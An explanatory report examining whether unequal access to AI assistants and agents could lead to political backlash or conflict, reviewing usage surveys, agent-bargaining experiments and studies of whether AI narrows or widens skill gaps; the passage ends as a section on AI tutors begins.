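# Could unequal access to AI assistants cause political backlash and conflict?

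## How could unequal access to AI assistants lead to political conflict?

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions and drafts text in ordinary language. An AI agent runs on the same kind of model but carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, such as searching for a flat, booking the viewings and negotiating the rent. AI cognitive augmentation means using an assistant or an agent to increase what a person can understand, produce, decide or get done. For example, a tenant who receives an eviction notice and cannot afford a lawyer can use a good assistant to work out whether the notice is valid and which deadline matters. The assistant can also help the tenant write a reply that a court will take seriously, but the tenant still decides what to do and signs the letter.

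Automation replaces a worker. A law firm that has AI do its paralegal's work and then lets the paralegal go is automating, even if it uses the same model as the tenant. The distinction between automation and augmentation becomes less clear as agents take over more of a task, but the two raise different political questions, because automation divides people by whether they keep their work and augmentation divides them by how much help they have.

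Some people can get much more help from AI than others, and some writers expect this to cause political trouble. Frazier (2026), in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, warns that the United States could become a country where the size of a person's AI budget determines how much justice, opportunity and political voice that person gets. (Tokens are the units of text by which AI companies measure and charge for use.) Frazier's main example is the courts. Landlords hire attorneys, tenants don't, and landlords win; in deportation cases, having a lawyer lowers the likelihood of removal by 35 percentage points. This evidence is about lawyers and applies to AI only by analogy. AI could also narrow the gap, since a tenant with no lawyer may gain more from a decent assistant than a landlord who already has a lawyer.

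### What an access gap consists of

An access gap is a difference between people or groups in whether they have AI, how good it is, or how much of it they can run. This definition follows *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026), which splits access to agents into availability, quality and quantity.

Availability depends first on whether anyone offers the product where a person lives, whether the law allows it, and whether the networks and hardware to run it exist. Price, language or a lack of skill can still shut a person out. Quality covers how well an agent reasons and plans, how fast and reliable it is, what outside systems it can reach, and how it tends to behave (pushiness may help in a negotiation and hurt in customer service). Sharp and colleagues expect reasoning and access to outside systems to matter most for inequality, because that access determines whether an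 agent can act or only advise. Cheap models may reason nearly as well as expensive ones while a few companies still control the connections to banks and databases.

Quantity is the number of agents a person can run at once. Ten agents can try ten approaches in parallel, and several mediocre agents sometimes outperform a single better one if they differ enough. Near-identical copies mostly repeat each other's work, so the benefit of buying more of them falls quickly.

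Earlier research on the digital divide (inequality in access to digital technology, in the skill to use it, and in the benefits drawn from it) dealt at length with tools such as spreadsheets and search engines, which also favour the people who have them. Sharp and colleagues give two reasons for treating agents differently. First, agents are delegates, so someone who runs fifty of them is closer to the head of a small firm than to the owner of a good tool. Second, agents deal with each other directly, so my neighbour's better agent may be negotiating against mine, whereas their faster laptop takes nothing from me.

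In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had language models bargain as buyers and sellers. Within the Qwen family, larger models got better deals in both roles. The choice of seller mattered more than the choice of buyer. When the seller was always GPT-3.5, a weak model, the price cuts obtained by the best and worst buyers differed by only 2.6%.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 company employees for a week, with $100 to spend for each employee and no human intervention once bargaining began. The company ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. People with Opus closed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got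 $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken folding bike went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku sold it to the same buyer. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on results. The participants were volunteers from a single AI company trading household items, so the dollar amounts should not be applied to rents or salaries, but the direction of the effect agrees with the earlier experiment.

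It is still unclear whether agents will be a worse source of inequality than the lawyers, tutors and accountants that people can already pay for. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) accepts the bargaining results as early evidence that the less well-equipped side loses, but leaves open how this compares with existing inequalities. It also says that agents could greatly reduce the power that online platforms hold over their users.

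### Benefits that depend on what others have

Whether one person's better AI harms anyone else depends on the kind of benefit. If an assistant warns a patient that two prescribed medicines are dangerous together, the benefit is absolute, because the patient gains just as much if every other patient gets the same warning. But if an assistant improves someone's job application letter, the benefit is relative and lasts only as long as the other applicants lack it. If every applicant's letter improves by the same amount, nobody's chances of getting the one job change.

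The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). *Progress on Tiptoe*, a 1977 review of the book in the Harvard Crimson, retells its image of a circus crowd in which one man stands on tiptoe to see better and soon everyone is on tiptoe. Hirsch never defined the term precisely, and later writers use it in different ways. *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal 2025) reconstructs his meaning as scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly so, such as seafront land or leadership jobs. If three attractive jobs are open, they go to the three highest-ranked applicants, however good the fourth may be. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift instead apply the term to goods whose value to their holder depends on the holder's place in the distribution, such as education and legal representation. An AI assistant can be positional in Brighouse and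 Swift's sense, because its value to its holder can depend on others having less of it. The jobs and flats it helps people compete for are often positional in Hirsch's sense.

The two kinds of benefit overlap more than the examples suggest. Brighouse and Swift call health a "latent" positional good because healthy people also compete better for jobs. Good medical advice therefore also gives people an advantage over others, though this advantage is small compared with the benefit of not being ill.

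In April 2023 the freelance marketplace Freelancer.com introduced a tool that wrote a cover letter tailored to a job post in one click, but only for members on its Plus plan ($8.95 a month) or above. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) compared workers with and without the tool, in a market where the average job drew about 51 bids. Access made letters more tailored and raised the chance of a callback by 5.2%, although the callback estimate did not hold up in robustness checks. The effect on the whole market is clearer. Before the tool, workers with well-tailored letters were more likely to hear back. Afterwards that correlation fell by 52%, both for letters written with the tool and for those written without it. Employers turned to workers' track records on the site, which may favour established freelancers over newcomers. The study found no change in overall hiring or wages.

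So a worker who used to win work by writing careful letters could lose that advantage because other people had the tool, even if the worker had never used it. This makes relative benefits politically awkward. Hirsch thought that economic growth had held off conflict over distribution by giving most people more of what they wanted, and that the conflict would return once they wanted things that growth could not provide more of.

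### From a gap to a conflict

The argument that unequal access to AI could end in conflict has five links.

1. An access gap exists, and it lasts long enough to matter.
2. The gap changes what people achieve: what they earn, whether they win in court, how their children do at school.
3. Those with less notice, and judge it unfair. Social scientists call the resulting resentment relative deprivation.
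4. The grievance finds organisation and opportunity, meaning leaders, money, allies, and a state unable or unwilling to stop it.
5. Backlash or violence follows. Backlash is organised political resistance within the law, such as votes, protests, boycotts and restrictive legislation; political violence is the use of force for political ends.

People with weaker AI assistants may not notice that they are losing out. After the Project Deal trades, participants rated the fairness of each deal on a scale where 4 was the balanced midpoint. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. Anthropic concludes that people on the losing end of such gaps might not realise it. That conclusion is limited because the participants did not know that the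 models differed. Someone who pays for the cheap plan knows that a more expensive one exists, and could resent that without ever seeing what they lost in a particular deal.

Drawing on research into social movements, Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that attitudes such as resentment seldom produce collective action alone. People also need a shared account of who is to blame and what should change, along with resources and a political opening. The tensions that new technology creates can lead to anything from gradual adjustment to violent conflict. The paper is theoretical and uses history as a guide to what might happen, without claiming that AI will repeat it.

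Even if each of the five links is plausible, it may be unlikely that all five hold. Suppose, hypothetically, that each link has a 70% chance of holding if the earlier ones hold. The chance that all five hold is then 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

That calculation works only if each probability assumes that the links before it have held. Estimating each link separately and then multiplying can give a badly wrong answer, because the links may share causes. Suppose half of all countries are fragile, with distrusted governments and steep inequality, and each link has a 90% chance of holding there, compared with 50% in the other half. Each link then averages 70% across all countries, and multiplying those averages gives 17%. But the chance of the full chain is 59% in the fragile countries and 3% in the others, which averages to 31%.

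A gap in access wide enough to make people angry can also make conflict less likely. It may push governments to subsidise access, or companies to cut prices, before anything worse happens. And if agents draft policy proposals and manage activist campaigns, as Sharp and colleagues think they might, the people with the strongest complaint about access would be the least equipped to organise around it.

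### Which outcome, and which grievance

The last link needs a separate estimate for each outcome. If each of the first four links keeps its invented probability of 70%, the chance that all four hold is about 24%. If votes for restrictions on AI then follow seven times in ten, the total probability is 17%, as before. If civil war follows one time in a thousand, the total is about 1 in 4,000.

The outcomes differ this much because they require different things from different people. Voting takes an individual little effort, though some party has to take up the grievance. Protests and strikes need many people willing to give up time or pay together. Sabotage needs only a handful, so it can happen in a country where nearly everyone is content. Civil war takes an armed organisation that can survive the state's attempts to destroy it. In a war between states, governments decide whether to fight,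 and the side with the inferior AI is a whole country, so the steps leading to war are different. It is therefore hard to judge the risk of civil war from how well anti-AI candidates do, or to predict the next election from an attack on a data centre.

What people are angry about matters just as much. Jedlička's examples of resistance to AI so far include hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage models by corrupting their training data, and the 2023 Writers Guild of America strike. The saboteurs wanted to halt the development of the most advanced models, and the writers wanted rules to protect them from the use of AI. Neither group was complaining about a lack of access to AI.

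*Access to AI compute is a social justice issue* (O'Malley, 2026) expresses a grievance about access. O'Malley, a British writer, keeps running out of tokens, considered asking for more as a Christmas present, and calls the shortage, with only a little exaggeration, one of the biggest problems in his life. He describes himself as middle-class and able to buy most reasonably priced things he wants. One essay proves little, but it illustrates that the people who feel a shortage of AI most keenly may be heavy users who want more, rather than people who have never had much of it.

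Complaints about jobs, wealth and data centres have causes other than unequal access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI may shift earnings from workers to the owners of capital, such as shareholders in firms that develop or use it. That could happen even if every citizen had the same excellent assistant. A household that objects to a data centre next door may object more if its neighbours use AI heavily. One way to distinguish these grievances is by what would settle them. Free access to the best models would address O'Malley's complaint, but it would not help an illustrator who has lost clients to AI. Political rhetoric tends to combine these grievances, as Frazier does when dividing the country into those who use AI and those who bear its burdens.

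No published study appears to have tested the full sequence from unequal access to political action. Even the early steps have received little study; Sharp and colleagues describe automated negotiation and large-scale delegation as largely unmeasured in real-world settings. Research on AI and politics has mostly focused on work and wealth. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), for instance, examines how threatened jobs and concentrated capital could strain democracy, and reports that many people fear for their own jobs while a majority seems optimistic about AI overall.

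The closest thing to a test of the later links also looks at jobs. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, which combines observational and experimental data from Western Europe, finds that people in occupations more exposed to AI are less likely to support redistribution, the left or the populist right, and more likely to support the mainstream right. This isn't the pattern we would expect if exposure to AI caused a political backlash. The paper suggests that people perceive AI's winners and losers differently from those of earlier automation. But exposure measures how relevant AI is to a person's occupation, and two people in the same exposed occupation can have very different assistants. It is still unknown how people with worse assistants vote.

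## Who has access to powerful AI, and is the gap closing?

Unequal access to AI can cause conflict only if the gap lasts. AI use differs between countries, between regions and between people with more and less education, and some of these gaps are narrowing while others are widening. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the use of Claude became more even across American states and less even across countries. Researchers know far more about whether people use AI than about how good their AI is.

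### Three levels of the digital divide

Early research on the digital divide counted who had a computer and an internet connection. For *Second-Level Digital Divide* (2002), the sociologist Eszter Hargittai asked internet users from a New Jersey county to find various things online. All of them had access, but they differed widely in whether they succeeded and how long they took. In *The Deepening Divide* (2005), the Dutch communication scholar Jan van Dijk described access as a sequence: people have to want the technology, get hold of it, learn to use it, and then find uses for it.

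Researchers now usually distinguish three levels of digital inequality: access, skill and use, and benefit. Benefit means what people get out of being online, such as a job, a lower price or a medical appointment. Two equally skilled people with the same connection can still benefit unequally, for instance because only one has the savings to act on what they find.

The gap in internet access narrowed greatly in rich countries. About half of American adults were online in 2000 and more than nine in ten by 2021, according to the Pew Research Center. Differences in use persisted. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) reviews early studies which found that better-off people spent more of their online time on email and news, while worse-off people spent more on social media and entertainment. Van Dijk and Alexander van Deursen found that less-educated Dutch people spent more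 of their free time online than highly educated people did, though more hours online did not mean more benefit.

AI may not follow the same pattern. According to *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, people in lower-income regions are more likely to see AI as a tool for learning and starting a business, while people in richer countries more often see it as a way to manage or change their lives.

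### Who uses AI

OpenAI (2026) reported in *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, or about one in seven people alive. Microsoft estimates that 27.5% of people aged 15 to 64 in developed countries used a generative AI tool in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 15.4% in developing countries (Malay Mail, 2026). The gap had widened by 1.5 percentage points since the second half of 2025. The United Arab Emirates had the highest rate, at 70.1%, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts many lower-income economies below 10%. Microsoft attributes the divide to unequal access to electricity and the internet, a lack of basic digital skills, and models that work better in English.

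The gap in percentage points could be widening now even if poorer countries will eventually catch up. New technologies tend to spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again once most likely users have them. If one country starts earlier than another, the gap between them grows for a while and shrinks only when the leader runs short of new users. Developed countries, at 27.5%, are nowhere near that point. A lack of electricity and networks, which take years to build, could stop poorer countries from catching up.

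In the United States, workers with more education are much more likely to use AI for their jobs. The Federal Reserve's *Employment and Job Quality*, part of a May 2026 household survey report, found that 43% of workers with a graduate degree had used generative AI for their job in the previous month, compared with 10% of those with a high school degree or less.

| Education | Used generative AI for work in the previous month | Say their employer encourages it |
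|---|---|---|
| High school degree or less | 10% | 8% |
| Some college or technical degree | 17% | 12% |
| Associate degree | 20% | 14% |
| Bachelor's degree | 34% | 27% |
| Graduate degree | 43% | 31% |

The Federal Reserve (2026) found in an October 2025 survey that 20% of workers under 30 used AI, compared with 31% of those aged 30 to 44, although AI is often seen as a young person's tool. Among workers with a disability, 19% used it, compared with 25% of other workers. These shares have probably risen since. Gallup (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, and that 16% used it daily. Gallup and the Federal Reserve asked about different periods, so their figures cannot be compared to measure how fast use grew.

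AI use also differs by income and occupation. *AI at Work* (2026), a survey by the progressive advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative and the polling firm Ipsos, found that 54% of white-collar workers used AI at work at least monthly, compared with 21% of blue-collar workers. Half of workers without a college degree who earned less than $50,000 never used it at work. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports that use at work also rises with education and income in South Korea, where it is highest among workers in their twenties and thirties.

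These surveys partly measure what jobs people have. A roofer has less to write than a lawyer and may have no use for a chatbot at work. Most AI use also happens outside work. Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026) classified 15 million interactions with Google's AI products, from 150 countries, by task and occupation. More than 86% were outside work, according to Google's *Understanding the AI economy*, and many dealt with chores such as taxes, licences and fines. The tenant facing eviction would need this kind of help, and the gap in access to it could be much smaller than the gap at work.

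AI use also varies by place. *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 32.9% of working-age people in metropolitan counties actively use AI, compared with 21.8% in counties with smaller towns and 16.2% in rural ones. College towns rank especially high. The estimates start from anonymised data on which Microsoft users open the major AI services, including those of other companies. Where a county has too few users to measure reliably, the model relies on data from neighbouring counties and the state, the age of the population and how urban the county is. The figure for a very small county, such as Harding County in New Mexico (population 635), is therefore mostly a prediction based on similar places. Microsoft users may also differ from other people, and no independent county data exist to check the results against.

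### Are places catching up?

The most detailed evidence on change over time comes from Anthropic, which publishes data on the use of its Claude models in a series called the Economic Index. Anthropic's report of September 2025 introduced a measure of use per person:

usage index = a place's share of Claude use ÷ its share of the working-age population

An index of Claude use divides each country's share of use by its share of the working-age population (ages 15 to 64), so a score of 1 means that a country uses Claude as much as its population would predict. The United States scored 3.62, with 21.6% of use and about 6% of the working-age population that the index counts. Israel scored 7.00 and Singapore 4.57, while India scored 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. A country with 1% more GDP per working-age person had about 0.7% more use per person, and income statistically accounted for about 71% of the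 variation between countries. The index counts conversations, not people, so a small group of programmers who use Claude all day can raise a country's score. Coding made up more than half of use in India, compared with about a third worldwide.

American states differed widely too. Washington, D.C. scored 3.82 and Utah 3.78, compared with 1.58 for New York and between 0.21 and 0.42 for the lowest quarter, which includes Alabama and Iowa. The Economic Index report that Anthropic (2026) published in March, based on a week of conversations in February, found that this gap had narrowed. In August 2025 the top five states had 30% of all per-person use, and by February they had 24%. (If every state and the capital used Claude equally, any five would have about 10%.)

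The narrowing slowed, however. Anthropic had earlier projected that states would reach roughly equal use per person in two to five years, but the new data lengthened that to five to nine years. One or two presidential elections would take place before then. The projection is also uncertain, since three more months of data roughly doubled it.

Across countries, use became more concentrated. The share of all per-person use in the 20 countries with the highest use per person rose from 45% in the previous report to 48% in this one. Microsoft's estimates also show a growing gap between richer and poorer countries, so the trend is unlikely to be specific to Claude.

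Microsoft and Anthropic agree less about American states. Microsoft estimates that Vermont is among the five states with the lowest use and Texas among the five with the highest. Anthropic's index for August 2025, which includes Washington, D.C., ranks Vermont ninth and Texas outside the top 20. Microsoft estimates how many people use any major AI service, whereas Anthropic counts conversations with one product, and its score for Vermont rests on only 430 of them. Anyone claiming that one state is falling behind another should therefore specify the measure.

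### Does a head start help?

If people get better at using AI through practice, those who started early could keep their advantage even after everyone has access. Anthropic's March 2026 report tested this by comparing people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with everyone else. Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded.

Conversations by the longer-standing users were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. Those users might have brought easier tasks, so Anthropic compared users within the same narrow type of task, such as financial analysis of a particular company. The difference fell to about 3 points. When Anthropic also controlled for the model, the country and whether the conversation was for work, study or personal use, the difference was about 4 points. Longer-standing users were also 7 points more likely to use Claude for work, and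 they were less likely to hand over a whole task without back-and-forth.

These controls cannot separate the effects of practice from those of selection. People who signed up early may have been more technical and so done better from their first day. People who got poor results may have quit, which would remove them from the group of longer-standing users. Anthropic acknowledges both possibilities. Following the same people from sign-up would help, especially if the study tracked those who quit. Claude's own assessment of a conversation is also an imperfect measure, since an experienced user might signal satisfaction more clearly without getting a better answer.

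Even if practice explains the whole difference, 4 points is a modest advantage that newcomers could gain by practising. An advantage that comes from education or technical background would last longer. It would also be consistent with a study described in InternetUA's *Багаті забирають більше від ШІ* (2026), in which Sai Wang of Hong Kong Baptist University and colleagues analysed Pew data on 10,087 American adults. They found that richer and better-educated people understood AI better and used it more often, and that education was the strongest factor. Such knowledge can help even people who don't use AI. For example, a job applicant who knows that a company screens CVs by machine can write one to suit it.

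### Who benefits

Evidence on benefits is weaker than evidence on use. In *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Fan and Nguyen (2026) value the time that AI currently saves at $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of GDP, which is roughly what the saved hours would cost as labour. The figure doesn't show who keeps the gain, since a worker who finishes early might go home or be given more work.

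Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that the value American consumers place on AI tools, beyond what they pay for them, rose from $112 billion to $172 billion a year by early 2026. The total grew by 54% while the value to the median user tripled, which suggests that the benefit became less concentrated among the people who valued AI most. This is some of the better evidence that the gap in benefits is closing, though it covers only people who use AI.

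Wage data point the other way. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The betrayal behind the data-center backlash*, reports an analysis by the investment firm Apollo of wages in 321 American occupations. In the 11 occupations with high exposure to AI, as measured by real use of Claude, inflation-adjusted wages grew 6.7 percentage points more slowly after 2023 than in occupations with low exposure. The slowdown was 10.7 points for the lowest-paid quarter of workers and not significant for the highest-paid quarter. Eleven occupations are too few for much confidence in the breakdown by pay. The result is also weak evidence about unequal access, because people in these occupations use AI heavily, and their wages may have suffered because AI can do part of their work.

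The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, concludes in *Who benefits from AI* that the benefits currently go to people who already have the education, income, workplace support and confidence to use AI. The economist Imas writes in *Who Uses AI (and How)?* that controlled studies, which give AI to all participants, tend to find the largest gains among less experienced workers. But when people choose whether to use AI, those who do tend to be more skilled and better paid.

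### Better AI for some people

Usage statistics count a person with a free chatbot and a person running a dozen agents as one user each. Yet Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned in a July 2026 speech, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, that workers with the most advanced and expensive models might outcompete those with basic ones. He presented this as a possible scenario, not a forecast.

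Most consumer AI tools are free or nearly free, according to Stanford HAI, but paying users get better models, higher usage limits or earlier access to new products. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026 for subscribers on its more expensive plans and opened them to people paying $20 a month about three months later, on December 2, as Fortune (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*.

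A $20-a-month AI subscription is a small expense for most American workers but out of reach for much of the world. It costs $240 a year, which is about 0.5% of $46,000, the median pay that Lichtenberg gives for American jobs with low exposure to AI. For someone who lives on $5 a day, it is 48 days' income.

Businesses that build AI into their own software usually pay per token, so their budget is the main limit on how much they use. Flat monthly plans have usage limits, which force users to ration the best model. The March 2026 report found that people with paid Claude accounts chose the top model, Opus, for 55% of computing and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational ones. On these accounts, the share of conversations using Opus rose by 1.5 percentage points for every extra $10 an hour paid in the occupation that usually does the task. Among customers paying by the token, it rose by 2.8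 points. Some of this selectiveness is sensible, since a student revising vocabulary gains little from the strongest model.

Some AI models are not available to everyone who can pay for them. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable is open to the public and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is available only to organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research that apply for it. This restriction doesn't disadvantage a tenant who wants help writing to a landlord, but a small security firm without approval might lose work to a rival that has it.

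AI companies also keep some of their most capable models to themselves. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Until a company releases such a model, outsiders can't buy a subscription that gives them the same access as its staff. Barr notes that AI speeds up the development of new AI, which could make a leading company's advantage harder to overcome than in earlier technologies.

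### The "token divide"

AI prices have fallen fast. In *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'*, Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns that falling prices alone will not close a growing gap in access to intelligence.

One reason Wheeler could be right is that the cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens used. If the price falls by 90%, someone who only wants a letter checked pays a tenth of what they used to. But if winning a contract now takes a team of agents that uses 20 times as many tokens as a single chatbot did, the cost of competing doubles.

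More valuable work does use more tokens. In a later Economic Index report, Anthropic matched work conversations to the occupations that usually do such tasks. A typical conversation in the best-paid third used 2.07 times as many tokens as one in the worst-paid third. For example, marketing managers earn about twice as much as editors, and conversations about their tasks used about 2.5 times as many tokens. There are large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about their tasks used a twentieth as many tokens. Anthropic also classified conversations by task rather than by the user's job, so a low-paid clerk who asks for a marketing plan counts under marketing managers.

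The case against Wheeler is that a good model is now very cheap. Artificial Analysis (2026), in *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, compared Ember with Muse Wonder on an index of general ability. Ember scored 36 to Wonder's 44 but cost about a fiftieth as much per task. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the same index, so the cheapest models are still well behind the best.

Open-weight models narrow the gap further because anyone is allowed to download and run them. The best ones are some months behind the leading closed models, so a poorer user may get roughly today's best AI next year. Running the largest models still takes expensive hardware or a paid hosting service, though competition among hosting companies keeps prices down.

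Falling prices solve most of the problem when the benefit of an AI model doesn't depend on which models other people use. Last year's model may be good enough to give a medical warning, for example. But when people compete, someone whose model has improved greatly can still lose to someone with a better one. Wheeler's warning is therefore most convincing for negotiation, litigation and competition for jobs, and least convincing for everyday advice.

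### People who can't use AI and people who don't want to

A low rate of AI use can mean that people are shut out, have little use for it, or dislike it, and usage data count all of them as non-users. People are shut out if they lack electricity or a network connection, or if the models handle their language badly. A retired accountant with fast broadband who tried a chatbot and disliked it has access but chooses not to use it.

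Differences in occupation cannot explain all of the gap in the United States. In a nationally representative survey, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*) found that some workers in most occupations and tasks use generative AI, but that in most of those occupations and tasks fewer than half do. People doing very similar work therefore differ in whether they use it. Dolan (2026, *How workers are actually using generative AI on the job*) reports survey evidence that use depends heavily on a worker's willingness to learn the technology.

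Willingness to use AI depends partly on working conditions. In the Federal Reserve's data, the workers with the least education were also the least likely to say that their employer encouraged them to use AI. Among employees who usually control how they do their tasks, 30% used it, compared with 20% of those with less control. A warehouse worker whose employer offers no tools, training or time to experiment may report no interest in AI but might answer differently in another job.

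Beliefs about AI also differ by education. In the Federal Reserve survey, 12% of workers with a high school degree or less agreed that AI would improve their career, and 17% worried that it would replace their job. Among workers with a graduate degree, the figures were 29% and 20%. A single survey cannot show whether people avoid AI because they expect little from it, or expect little because they have never used it. A trial could test this by giving some non-users free access, training and time to practise. If most of them kept using AI afterwards, they had probably lacked the opportunity before. If most of them stopped, cheaper subscriptions would do little to close the gap.

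## Does AI widen or narrow differences in what people can do?

Suppose two people do the same task without help, and one scores 40 and the other 80. How AI changes the gap depends on whether it replaces their skill or multiplies it. If it replaces skill, each person can hand in either their own work or the tool's, whichever is better. If the tool's work scores 100, both people score 100 and the gap disappears. If AI instead multiplies skill by 1.5, they score 60 and 120, and the gap grows from 40 points to 60.

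| | Neither has AI | Both have AI | Only the stronger person has AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces skill | 40 and 80 | 100 and 100 | 40 and 100 |
| AI multiplies skill by 1.5 | 40 and 80 | 60 and 120 | 40 and 120 |

Equal access to AI closes the gap between a stronger and a weaker person completely if AI replaces skill. If AI instead multiplies skill, raising the stronger person's output from 80 points to 120 and the weaker person's from 40 to 60, the gap widens from 40 points to 60, although the stronger person still produces twice as much.

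Going without AI leaves the weaker person 60 points worse off if AI replaces skill, but only 20 points worse off if it multiplies skill. So exclusion hurts the weaker person most where AI would do most to narrow the gap. A study that finds large gains for weak performers also shows how much they lose if they can't get the tool. In trials, researchers hand out the tool themselves, but elsewhere better-educated people use AI more, so real life can look more like the last column of the table.

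### Where AI helps weaker performers most

In an experiment published in 2023, the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang tested ChatGPT on professional writing tasks with 444 college-educated people. Barr reports that it cut the time taken by 40% and raised quality by 18%, and that the people who had done worst without it improved the most. Models have since improved so much that these figures are mainly of historical interest.

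*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers during the staggered introduction of an AI assistant. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers improved in both speed and quality, while the most experienced gained a little speed and lost a little quality. An earlier version of the paper put the gain for novices and low-skilled workers at 34%. The assistant was trained on the conversations of the company's most successful workers, so its suggestions could pass their methods on to beginners but offered little new to those top workers.

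Weaker workers may also use such tools more when an employer provides them. In a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, *Generative AI in Action* (2026) divided customer-service workers into five groups by their earlier customer ratings. The usage rate was 39.3% in the lowest-rated group and 18.3% in the highest-rated. All the workers had been in the job for less than a year, so the experiment doesn't show whether this pattern holds for more experienced workers.

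Workers in the same job tend to have similar schooling, because employers select for it. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, therefore recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina with widely different levels of education. Each participant received an email from a fictional boss about a business problem, studied several sources of information, and wrote a reply diagnosing the problem and proposing a solution. Some participants, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4.1.

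Without AI, the more educated group outscored the less educated group by 0.548 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread, and someone one standard deviation above the average usually outscores about 84% of people.) With AI, the gap was 0.139, about a quarter as large. The less educated group gained 1.242 standard deviations and the more educated group gained 0.834.

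If only the more educated group had AI, these figures imply a gap of 1.382 standard deviations (their original lead of 0.548 plus their gain of 0.834), about ten times the gap when both groups have it. This is close to the case in which AI replaces skill.

After the task, participants answered questions about it without AI. Those who had used the assistant did no worse than those who hadn't, and the less educated among them did slightly better, by 0.171 standard deviations. They still trailed the more educated AI users by 0.200. So most of the levelling disappeared without the tool. The experiment took about 21 minutes, too short to show what months of practice would do.

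### When people have to judge the AI's advice

A trial in Kenya found the opposite pattern. Otis, Clarke and colleagues studied 640 small-business owners for five months and gave a random half an AI business adviser that ran on GPT-4. On average, the adviser had no clear effect on revenue or profit. But according to the published version of the study, *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of the adviser, and those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%.

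The stronger and weaker business owners asked similar questions and got similar advice. But the stronger owners were more likely to carry out suggestions specific to their business, while the weaker ones were more likely to follow generic recommendations, according to *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review of the field. The average effect was close to zero, so reporting only the average would have hidden that some owners were losing money.

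*Verified, not generated* (2026) offers an explanation for the conflicting results. AI tends to narrow gaps when it supplies expertise that weaker users lack, or when its output on the task is reliably good, and to widen them when users must decide for themselves what to accept. In a study of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, the weaker half improved by about 43% and the stronger half by 17% on tasks that the model could do well. On a task beyond the model's ability, consultants with AI were less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

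The two-person example can show why reliability matters. Suppose the tool's answer scores 100 when it is good and 0 when it is bad. The stronger person can spot a bad answer and do the work alone instead, scoring 80, but the weaker person accepts every answer. If three answers in ten are good, the stronger person averages 86 (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 80) and the weaker person averages 30, which is worse than the 40 they would have scored alone. If nine answers in ten are good, they average 98 and 90, so the gap between them shrinks from 56 points to 8. Better models may therefore help people with poor judgement more than training in how to check AI would, at least on tasks where the models rarely fail.

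People's skill at checking AI output may also diverge over time. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) models people who decide how much effort to put in after seeing the AI's output. Someone who can't tell good output from bad, but knows it is usually good, has little reason to work hard. People who can tell the difference put in effort where the AI has failed, and so keep learning. In the model, the population eventually splits into a low-skill and a high-skill group with few people in between. No one has yet observed such a split in a real workforce.

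The ability to check AI differs from ordinary academic ability. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), participants taught themselves a technical subject with either a language model or traditional materials. Skill at getting useful answers from the model, filtering them and verifying them predicted who gained from using it, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People who lacked this skill gained little or did worse. Giving participants maps of how the subject's concepts fit together made results less unequal, so a well-designed product could supply some of the judgement that users lack.

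### AI tutors

AI tutors could matter more for long-run inequality than AI at work, because they affect what children can later do without help. Two trials reported in 2026 had very different results.

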